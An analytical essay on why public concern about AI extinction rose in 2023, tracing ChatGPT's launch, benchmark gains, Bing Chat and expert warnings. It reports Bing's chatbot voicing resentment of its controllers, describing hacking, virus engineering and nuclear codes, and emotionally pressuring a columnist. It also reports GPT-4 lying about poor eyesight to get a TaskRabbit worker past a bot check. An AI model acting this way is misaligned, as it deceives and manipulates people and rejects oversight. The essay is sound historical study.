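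Hardly anyone outside the industry was paying attention, though. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents in which OpenAI forecast revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 from everything it sold, and $200 million for 2023, when it expected ChatGPT to draw customers in.

Some customers were already chatting with the model. When the contractors sorted a sample of prompts by purpose, 8.4% were chat, behind writing tasks, questions and brainstorming. The Playground was an unpleasant place to chat because the model's replies appeared in the same box as the user's text, as a continuation of the same document, and the page was meant for people who planned to build something. A supporter of the hands-on explanation could argue that this was still too awkward to count.

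### Chat pages before ChatGPT

Putting GPT-3 on a chat page was an obvious idea from the start. In 2020 Andrew Mayne, one of the model's first users, built an app with separate bots for purposes such as playing games, searching the web or talking. OpenAI showcased the app when it launched GPT-3. Mayne writes in *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels* that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked whether he would release it to the public, but he never did. Rohrer's Project December, which opened to the public that summer, had a chat page and a base model, and it stayed obscure for a year.

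In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, also put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a free web page for users in the United States. It ran on a model as large as GPT-3, with extra training for conversation. Within days reporters had got it to criticise Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to repeat the false claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Coverage focused on these remarks and then died down. In September, former Google researchers opened Character.AI, where anyone could talk to imitations of celebrities and fictional characters for free. It won devoted users, who mostly treated it as entertainment.

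OpenAI had no more success with a chatbot it demonstrated at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in 2022. It caused "virtually no buzz", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Then in November Meta launched Galactica, which wrote scientific text, and had to take it offline when it produced false research. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said he had thought it was unlikely to succeed after so many general-purpose chatbots had failed.

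| Product | Chat page | Assistant training | Price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in the Playground, 2020 | No | No | Free in the early beta, then paid | Excited demonstrations by developers |
| Project December, 2020–2021 | Yes | No | $5 | A small audience, publicity after a year |
| InstructGPT in the Playground, 2022 | No | Yes | Free credit, then paid | Some technology news |
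| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Yes | Mainly for conversation | Free | Brief coverage of its offensive remarks |
| Character.AI, September 2022 | Yes | Mainly for playing characters | Free | Devoted users, little general news |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes | Yes, for tasks and conversation | Free | A million users in five days |

BlenderBot 3 is the most useful comparison here because it also had a free chat page and a large model, but it wasn't useful. According to Kahn, in the first 24 hours after ChatGPT's release, a software executive had it debug his code, a food blogger got a cookie recipe, a dermatologist asked it medical questions, and students gave it their homework. People had little reason to bring such tasks to a bot made for small talk. Evidently, neither a free chat page nor assistant training was enough on its own to win a big audience, but the combination was. I wouldn't rely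 on this too heavily, since the table has only six products and they differ in other ways, including how good their underlying models were.

None of the six caused a noticeable wave of fear about human extinction when it came out. Small audiences could explain this for the first five, but ChatGPT had a large audience, and in its first weeks people argued about its mistakes, its bias and its use for cheating at school.

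### What OpenAI added to make ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model, using the same process as for InstructGPT but with conversations added. According to OpenAI, human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, sometimes with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies in the middle of conversations, so that the reward model learned to judge the next reply in a conversation as well as single answers.

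The effects of the chat page and the assistant training can't be fully separated, because the training used conversation data. A follow-up question like "make it shorter" works well only if the page keeps the earlier messages and the model has learned how to use them. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews with ChatGPT's makers, Fedus said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

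John Schulman, another founder, told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities, measured by standard benchmarks, didn't differ much from those of earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". He said it was better at working out what people meant, and they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Leike agreed that it was not "a fundamentally more capable model" and said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

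This is strong evidence about the step from early 2022 to ChatGPT. It is much weaker evidence about the step from 2020, because GPT-3.5 was itself an improvement on GPT-3, and a nicer page alone wouldn't have given a user in the summer of 2020 ChatGPT's answers. The models were also still improving in late 2022, when OpenAI put a somewhat better tuned one on the API days before ChatGPT's launch. That release got little notice outside the field, which fits the view that packaging mattered, but ChatGPT followed so soon that it would have overshadowed almost any release.

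ChatGPT's makers also had a reason to stress how little was new. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team hadn't thought of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", since GPT-3.5 was already in use. That argument for releasing it would have been weaker if the model had been much more capable. But outsiders could check Schulman's point about benchmarks, and the team's surprise suggests that they meant what they said.

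### What OpenAI's staff expected

OpenAI nearly dropped the chatbot. In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Brockman told *Forbes* that nobody at the company had been "that enamored by it". In the autumn of 2022 Altman and his colleagues shelved it in favour of bots for particular professions. Those didn't catch on inside the company either, partly because OpenAI lacked the right data to train them. Meanwhile, image generators such as Stable Diffusion were exciting the public, and in November OpenAI went back to the chatbot.

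Early testers had given little sign of how popular the chatbot would become. Brockman told Kahn that they weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. In 2026 he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use it. The team also gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Nick Turley, who ran the product, emailed each of them daily. Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

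The Verge reports that in an internal poll on how many people would use ChatGPT, most staff guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called a guess of a million wildly optimistic. Willison quotes an account of a betting pool on the first week, in which the highest bet was 100,000. These may be different polls, or the same one remembered differently. ChatGPT had a million users in five days, at least 20 times what most of the staff in the first poll expected. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth as much hype.

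When asked what was driving ChatGPT's popularity, Leike said "we don't understand". Schulman had expected people to find it intuitive, but he hadn't expected it to become so popular, and he remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. Brockman told Stratechery that he had misjudged ChatGPT because GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and once the staff had used it, they could see only the flaws in the older model. Agarwal similarly said that people who work with these models all day forget how surprising they are to everybody else.

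Yao (2023), in *The Story Behind ChatGPT*, reports that Brockman credited ChatGPT's success partly to a "super simple" page, extra work to make the model feel more "alive", and the fact that it was free. I think that mostly explains why so many people used it. But the page and the assistant training don't seem to be the whole explanation, because testers had both for months and many were unimpressed. Their versions were probably rougher than the final one, though Schulman remembered them more fondly than Brockman did. Even so, something besides the product changed at the launch. Most likely, people could now see what others were doing with it, and shared screenshots gave ideas to those who didn't know what to ask a chatbot.

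That favours the version of the hands-on explanation in which use must be widespread before it affects anyone much. The testimony is also limited evidence about alarm, because Heaven and the other interviewers were asking the makers why ChatGPT became popular. None of the makers reported that the testers were frightened. In Kahn's long article of January 2023, ordinary users turn to ChatGPT for recipes, computer code and homework, and the prospect of catastrophe comes from Altman, who told investors that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us".

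So ease of use explains adoption well, but there is little evidence that it directly caused concern about catastrophe. If it had, worry should have risen quickly among the people who tried ChatGPT in December. Pew's December survey came too early to show this, but searches about existential risk stayed low until spring, though ChatGPT had been just as easy to use for months. An indirect effect is more plausible, since people who became interested in chatbots over the winter may have paid more attention to what they heard about them next.

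The timing of the launch at least made these questions easier to study. Some of the staff wanted to wait and release the chatbot with GPT-4, but Schulman and Altman argued for releasing it earlier. If they hadn't, the public would have been introduced to the chat page, the assistant training and a much stronger model all at once.

### Could assistant training have made people less afraid?

A model that rambles could be more alarming than one that answers questions well. A base model will write in any voice the prompt suggests, including that of a machine that hates people, as Rohrer showed with C41N. Assistant training gives the model one voice, which raters choose by ranking the replies they like higher.

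The raters liked modesty. Leike told Heaven that the model was supposed to make clear that it was an AI, not claim an identity or abilities it didn't have, and refuse some requests. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" wasn't in anybody's instructions. It emerged in training, and the raters ranked it highly. Agarwal thought they had begun to reward what they considered good practice, such as not pretending. The habit became so strong that OpenAI listed it among ChatGPT's faults on launch day, but it's hard to be terrified of a model that keeps saying it is only a language model.

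A model that follows instructions also looks like it is under control. It may even draw attention to a different danger, that people will use it as a tool to do harm. When InstructGPT came out, Leike warned that its obedience made it easier to abuse, since someone could readily steer it into being more racist.

Caution can also drive away a chatbot's users. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that BlenderBot had been boring because Meta had made it safe, for example by having it change the subject when a user brought up religion. He had an interest in defending his company's researchers, and BlenderBot wasn't all that safe, since it had insulted Zuckerberg. But if he was even partly right, ChatGPT had to be useful as well as polite to succeed.

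The assistant training may have raised alarm too. It let ordinary people see abilities that had previously taken awkward prompts to bring out, and it made the program seem more like a person. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early news item on ChatGPT, half-jokingly credited it with a personality because it apologised for misbehaving. Brockman's team had wanted it to feel alive, and its manner was lifelike, but it also constantly reminded users that it wasn't a person.

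Nobody knows which effect was larger. A proper test would give one group a model with assistant training and a similar group the same model without it, and ask both about extinction before and after. Nobody seems to have done this at the time. The closest accidental equivalent was Bing Chat in February 2023, which was also a free chatbot on a simple page but was much ruder to users.

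## How much did GPT-4's greater ability matter?

ChatGPT's makers could fairly say that it was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, clearly was. Searches about existential risk and warnings from famous scientists both took off that spring, so perhaps the models had finally become capable enough to frighten people. GPT-4 could have alarmed its users directly, and it could also have alarmed a few experts, whose warnings then reached everyone else.

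### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

The best single measure is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Guessing would get 25% right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the test, reports 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The scores are reasonably comparable because all three models were given up to five solved examples before each question.

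*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) compares several OpenAI models on the multiple-choice half of the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. The model labelled GPT-3 in the paper was a later version tuned to follow instructions, so the original might have done worse. The other figures in the table come from OpenAI's report, which has no scores for GPT-3 on those tests.

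| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 34.2% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Bar exam, total out of 400 | – | 213 | 298 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | – | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing, out of 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Advanced Placement English Literature, out of 5 | – | 2 | 2 |

On MMLU, the larger gain came before GPT-4. GPT-3.5 scored 26 points higher than GPT-3, and GPT-4 added another 16. The two gains look more alike when measured by errors, because the share of wrong answers roughly halved each time, from 56% to 30% and then to 14%. Assistant training had hardly changed InstructGPT's benchmark scores, so most of the first gain probably came from a better underlying model. People who tried free ChatGPT in December 2022 were therefore using a model far more knowledgeable than the GPT-3 of 2020.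 If that kind of knowledge frightens people, much of the fear should have come before GPT-4.

Bar exam scores followed the opposite pattern, rising slightly with GPT-3.5 and sharply with GPT-4. Katz and colleagues tested ChatGPT separately, and it scored 49.2%, compared with 68% for the average law student. GPT-4 was the first of these models to beat the student average.

Two of the same researchers had earlier tested GPT-3.5 on a different practice exam, in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022). It scored 50.3% with their best prompt, which was better than they had expected after two decades of work on related problems. They predicted that a model might pass within 18 months, and one did in less than three months. So GPT-3.5 had already surprised specialists who tested it carefully, at a time when most people were using it for things like poems and recipes.

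### Was GPT-4 really in the top tenth?

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Newspapers repeated this result more than any other, and it made the improvement over a few months sound enormous.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) disputes OpenAI's percentile. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who take the February exam have already failed the July one, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4 would be at about the 68th percentile among July's candidates, and at about the 62nd among first-timers.

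Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile on the essays. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about how the essays had been graded. The researchers who ran the original test rejected the conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

GPT-4 still passed an exam that GPT-3.5 had failed badly. A score of 266 is enough to pass in New York, and 270 is enough in nearly every state that uses the exam. Martínez himself calls the improvement impressive. The headline figure matters more than the corrected one for explaining the alarm in the spring of 2023, because people heard the headline figure at the time. Hardly any of them could have told from using the model whether it had scored in the 68th or the 90th percentile.

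### Could ordinary users see the difference?

GPT-4 improved least at some of the things people most often asked ChatGPT to do. It got the same mark as GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, an entrance test for American graduate schools, and did no better on two Advanced Placement English exams, which American pupils take for college credit. But in the semifinal of the US biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th. Someone who wanted a birthday poem or a school essay would have seen much less improvement than someone with a hard question about cell biology. Many everyday requests are too simple to show the difference, which OpenAI said appeared once a task was complex enough.

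OpenAI also compared the two models on 5,214 requests from users of ChatGPT and the API. Paid raters saw one answer from each model in random order, without knowing which was which, and judged which was closer to what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the requests.

This is almost the same as InstructGPT's 71% against GPT-3 with a good standard prompt, but the two figures can't be used to compare the improvements. Each percentage shows how often one model's answer was preferred, but not by how much. It also depends on the model used for comparison. InstructGPT was compared with a model that often failed to answer at all, while GPT-4 was compared with one that already answered politely and usually to the point, so a large gain in knowledge might decide only the harder requests. The requests also differed. For the GPT-4 test, OpenAI removed sensitive requests,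 very common ones and short ones such as "Hello, ChatGPT!", on which the models would have been hardest to tell apart.

The figure still gives a rough idea of how visible the improvement was. If GPT-4's answer was never the worse one, and raters picked at random when they saw no difference, they would have seen an improvement in about 40% of requests. The raters also compared both answers, whereas a user normally sees only one. A subscriber who switched to GPT-4 would probably have noticed fewer mistakes over a week of work, but this would have been only an indirect reason to worry about humanity.

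### Who used GPT-4 in the spring of 2023?

Most ChatGPT users did not use GPT-4 that spring. The free version ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was for subscribers who paid $20 a month. OpenAI limited how much even subscribers could use it, because it expected a severe shortage of computing capacity. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API. Some people also used the model through other companies' products. *Evolution not revolution* (Scharth, 2023) mentions the language app Duolingo and the teaching website Khan Academy among GPT-4's first customers.

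The other main way to use GPT-4 was Bing Chat. Just after GPT-4's release, Microsoft disclosed that Bing had been running an early version of it for five weeks. Morris (2023), in *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*, reported on 16 March that there was now almost no wait for an account, and suggested Bing as the best way to try GPT-4. From then on, nearly anyone could use the stronger model for free.

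So the people who knowingly used GPT-4 were a minority of chatbot users, who were themselves a minority of the public. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports that even in May 2023, most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had tried it. In February, Bing's testers had used the most capable chatbot then available to the public without knowing that it was GPT-4, and some of them became alarmed.

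### The Bing Chat episode

Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist, was one of the first testers of Bing Chat. In his first column about it he wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On the evening of 14 February he talked to it for two hours, and two days later he published *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023).

Roose started by asking about the chatbot's name, its instructions and what caused it stress, and its answers were mostly cheerful and full of emojis. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind where people hide their darkest wishes. The chatbot replied that it didn't know whether it had one. When Roose asked it to try, and to be "as unfiltered as possible", it wrote that it was tired of its rules and of the team that controlled it, and that it wanted to be free,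 powerful and alive.

When he kept asking, the chatbot described hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. When he asked what it would do if it could take any action, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. Microsoft's safety filter deleted that message almost immediately.

After about an hour, the chatbot said that its real name was Sydney, which had been Microsoft's code name for it, and that it was in love with Roose. He answered that he was happily married. It told him that he wasn't, and that he and his wife had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. When he changed the subject to garden rakes, it gave him sensible advice on buying one, then went back to asking for his love.

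Roose knew how language models work and had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots. He had rolled his eyes at the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. He also told his readers that he had pushed Bing beyond ordinary questions and that it could not do the things it talked about. Still, the conversation left him with trouble sleeping. He no longer thought factual errors were the main problem with chatbots. He worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things and might one day carry out dangerous acts of their own.

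In this account, a man used a capable chatbot and came away with something near catastrophic concern. That is about as close as any well-known account from early 2023 comes to what the hands-on explanation predicts. The chatbot also compared Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien said in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* that he was deeply unsettled even though he knew how it worked.

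Most testers had no such experience. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post on the first week of testing, reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up. The problems arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. In a follow-up post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it limited conversations to five questions each and 50 a day. Only about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages, and most people found what they wanted within five questions. Microsoft had made a two-hour conversation like Roose's impossible by the time Bing Chat was open to nearly everyone.

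### Did Bing's manner alarm people more than its ability?

Roose used the same chatbot for both columns, and its underlying ability had not changed between them. He recommended it after it behaved like a librarian, then lost sleep the week it behaved like a jealous teenager. Its manner seems to explain his different reactions, although the second conversation was also much longer and more personal than a search for a lawnmower.

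Press coverage also focused on how Bing's chatbot behaved. Mollman (2023) wrote that people had largely expected Bing to use OpenAI's technology but not to act so weirdly. Reporters in February did not know that the model was GPT-4. When ChatGPT's subscribers got GPT-4 a month later, no comparable scandal followed. Scharth had expected this because OpenAI appeared to have trained that version heavily on human feedback. The GPT-4 technical report showed that the model could behave very badly without such training.

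Roose's questions partly prompted the replies he got. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares the conversation to improvised theatre, in which each player goes along with what the other has set up. By asking the chatbot, Sydney, for its darkest desires, Roose offered it the part of the villain. But he hadn't asked it to declare its love for him, and he was most disturbed when it kept doing so.

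A hostile manner isn't enough to alarm people, though. BlenderBot 3 insulted its owner's chief executive in August 2022, and people found that funny or embarrassing. C41N, the villain on Rohrer's chat page, threatened humanity in 2020 without alarming many people. Bing Chat could argue with someone for an hour, remember what he had told it about his marriage and use that against him. The examples are few, but they suggest that Bing Chat probably had to be both hostile and good enough to be convincing, since a model that good did not frighten people while it was polite.

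### Why some experts changed their minds

The best-known convert was Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. In early May 2023 he announced that he had left Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. "I have suddenly switched my views", he told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). He had come to think that AI would soon be much more intelligent than people, and asked how humanity would survive that.

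Hinton, who would later warn of human extinction, had known about GPT-3 from the beginning and understood it far better than most people. In June 2020 he joked on Twitter that extrapolating from its performance gave 4.398 trillion parameters as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

He gave interviewers several reasons for the change:

- **GPT-4's knowledge.** He told the BBC that GPT-4 knew far more than any person, though its reasoning was still worse, according to TechPowerUp (2023).
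- **The speed of progress.** AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* quotes his advice to compare AI with how it was five years ago and project the difference forward.
- **A joke.** He told Lazarus, writing for *The Spectator*, that he had been shocked when PaLM, a Google model, could explain why a joke was funny. He concluded that this might be a better form of intelligence than ours.
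- **Shared learning.** People pass on what they know a sentence at a time, while copies of a neural network can share what each has learned far more efficiently. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes this as another turning point for him.

Only the first of these is specifically about GPT-4. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the public couldn't use it that year. The point about shared learning applies to neural networks in general and would have been just as true in 2020, but his opinion of how these networks compared with brains had changed. MIT Sloan reported that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain.

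OpenAI had also shown GPT-4 privately to a few prominent people in 2022. According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that GPT-4's performance led Hinton and his former student Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, to discuss the imminent arrival of AGI before ChatGPT came out. If that is right, GPT-4 affected Hinton months before the public had heard of it, and ChatGPT's success played no part in that. However, the account is second-hand, and Hinton gives more weight to other things in his own interviews.

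Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, says he began to change his mind about AI risk in the winter after ChatGPT's release. He wrote in 2023 that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years. GPT-4 was not released until March, so it can at most have strengthened a worry he already had.

Researchers at Microsoft pointed most directly to their own use of GPT-4. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described months of experiments with an early version. Because the answers to standard tests might be in the training data, they invented unusual tasks of their own. In one, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spreading the eggs on the book in three rows of three and laying the laptop on top. They concluded that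 GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

That was a striking claim, though it came from Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. The claim was mainly about intelligence. The paper discusses misinformation, bias and jobs, but its tone is closer to wonder than to fear. People who had studied the same evidence could disagree about how to feel, as Gwern and nostalgebraist had in 2020. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same models and continued to dismiss the idea that they threatened humanity.

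The speed of progress explains better than any single model why GPT-3 had not moved these experts. In 2020, anyone looking only at GPT-3 saw a flawed program that wrote well. By 2023, they could compare it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and see that mistakes on a broad test of knowledge had halved twice in under three years. Gwern had seen a similar trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but in 2020 others could still reasonably expect the improvement to stop.

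### Did GPT-4 alarm the public directly?

There is little evidence that GPT-4's greater ability mattered. Monmouth already found raised worry about human survival in January, when few people had used GPT-4. In YouGov's American polls, the share who feared the end of the human race did not rise between April and November, although more people used the stronger models over those months. Neither pollster compared GPT-4's users with people who had used only the free version, which would be the proper test.

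Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from the launch of ChatGPT to early June 2023. Discussion surged in April. They connect the surge with GPT-4, but by then the model had been out for weeks and the first open letter had also appeared. The most common subject was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent, and extinction was not among the ten most common. An automatic classifier rated comments about AGI and the GPT models positive more often than negative. A fifth of all the comments came from a single forum for people fascinated by the prospect of superhuman AI, so they are weak evidence about the general public. But if using GPT-4 had frightened people, that forum is one of the places where the fear should have been easiest to find.

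Users could not have discovered the most frightening story about GPT-4's abilities for themselves. OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether an early version could act on its own. According to OpenAI, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Melanie Mitchell later argued that people had given it much more direction than the news reports implied. Subscribers who knew about the incident had read about it in the news.

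The case for an indirect effect, through the experts GPT-4 alarmed, is stronger. Hinton named GPT-4 among the reasons for his concern, and his resignation made headlines around the world. But he also named a model from 2022, and Bengio was worried before March, when GPT-4 was released, so at least some of the warnings would probably have come without it. Hinton's warning also cannot have caused the worry that YouGov measured at the beginning of April, four weeks before he spoke out.

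## Could expert warnings and the news of the day explain the difference?

Hinton's warning was one of four that made headlines between the end of March and the end of May 2023. People could hear about these warnings without having used a chatbot. If such warnings alarmed the public, people may have stayed calm about GPT-3 because no famous scientist told them to worry, or because the pandemic left little room in the news for warnings about AI.

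### The four warnings of 2023

| Date in 2023 | Warning | Wording | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and more than 31,000 others |
| 29 March | Essay in *TIME* | "Shut it all down" | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 1 May | Announcement of a departure from Google | The progress of the past five years, projected forward, is "scary" | Geoffrey Hinton |
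| 30 May | Statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | The risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), warned of both catastrophe and more familiar harms. Its signatories described an "out-of-control race" to build minds that even their creators couldn't reliably control. They asked about propaganda and lost jobs first, and then, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Their notes cite both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique that didn't discuss extinction, and books about machines that surpass their makers. Gary Marcus, one of the two critics who had called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit", was among the signatories, according to The Decoder. Nirit Weiss-Blatt points out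 in Techdirt that many people signed without believing that AI threatened human existence.

The letter is dated 22 March, but most people probably heard of it a week later. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, reports in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) that he signed on 29 March. If the letter became news around then, GPT-4 had already been out for two weeks, and YouGov's American poll of 3 April came less than a week later. None of the repeated polls was taken between GPT-4's release and the letter.

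Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in response to the letter, which had 1,125 signatories at the time, according to Business Insider. He thought a pause was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters and to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

Hinton had not signed the letter, because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies while he worked at Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his departure on 2 May. He later said on the radio that he had left to "blow the whistle" about machines "getting control over us" (WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*).

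The May statement is a single 22-word sentence that puts extinction from AI beside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told *The New York Times* that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message. The organisers wrote in the center's *Statement on AI Risk* that experts found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to show how many others shared them. The signatories include John Schulman, who had argued for releasing ChatGPT early, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

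### What the same people said in 2020

In July 2020, when Twitter users were widely discussing GPT-3, Sam Altman said the hype was "way too much". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023.

MIT Technology Review's interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), published on 3 November, the day of the American presidential election, does not discuss danger from AI. Hinton already believed that deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, would "be able to do everything", but he thought this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs and a massive increase in scale. He said GPT-3 wrote "wonderful text" and must understand a lot to do so, though it was unclear how much. He put its size at about a thousandth of the brain's. When asked for his most contrarian view of AI's future, he joked that his contrarian views always became mainstream within five years.

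Hinton expected machines to match people one day, but this did not alarm him until much later. In 2023 he said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Bengio has described a similar change in his expectations, so neither man had much reason to raise an alarm over GPT-3.

Gwern and Andy Jones, among others, raised the alarm in 2020, but they wrote for readers who already followed AI. The general arguments were also available in books that Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had published before GPT-3 came out, and the pause letter cites all three. The coverage of GPT-3 includes no joint warning from famous scientists and company heads that this model had brought the danger closer.

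This difference between 2020 and 2023 doesn't prove that warnings cause alarm. GPT-3 may have been too weak to worry either the experts or the public, in which case the experts' silence doesn't explain why the public was calm. Experiments can separate the effect of warnings from the effect of a model's abilities, because the experimenter decides who hears the warning.

### Do warnings change people's minds?

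The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, ran two studies of news items about AI and extinction. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first, by Alexia Georgiadis. It used 500 American and Dutch participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. Fifty people read or watched each of ten items. Before and after, they listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it.

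The participants' average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% of them added AI to their list or moved it higher, with figures for individual items ranging from 26% to 64%. The items included a CNN video and a CNBC article about Stephen Hawking's warning. Hawking died in 2018, so people could have heard his warnings by the time GPT-3 came out. But the participants answered in December 2022, when ChatGPT was already in the news.

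The second study, in April 2023, tested some of the warnings from that spring on 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. The table shows the results from the Existential Risk Observatory's summary, with changes in the average estimate rounded.

| Item | Added AI or moved it up | Change in estimated chance of extinction | Change in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on AI "going rogue" | 52% | +8 points | +1.5 |
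| CNN, Stuart Russell on the pause | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the pause | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky's essay | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | – | +4 points | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | About 30% | +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | About 30% | +8 points | +0.7 |

Yudkowsky's essay, the most extreme of the items, raised the average estimate most. The Observatory attributes the weaker results for Fox News to trust, since only 55% and 62% of the people who saw its two items trusted the channel at all, compared with more than 80% for *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME*. But the gap between 48% and 30% is only nine people in groups of 50, which could be due to chance.

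Neither study had a control group. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for when asked the same question about extinction again. Participants also answered within minutes, so their answers don't show what they believed a month later. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first study, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

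A far larger set of experiments avoids the worst of these problems. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to different groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. People who saw the headlines about the threat to humanity rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which is too uncertain to count as a finding after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

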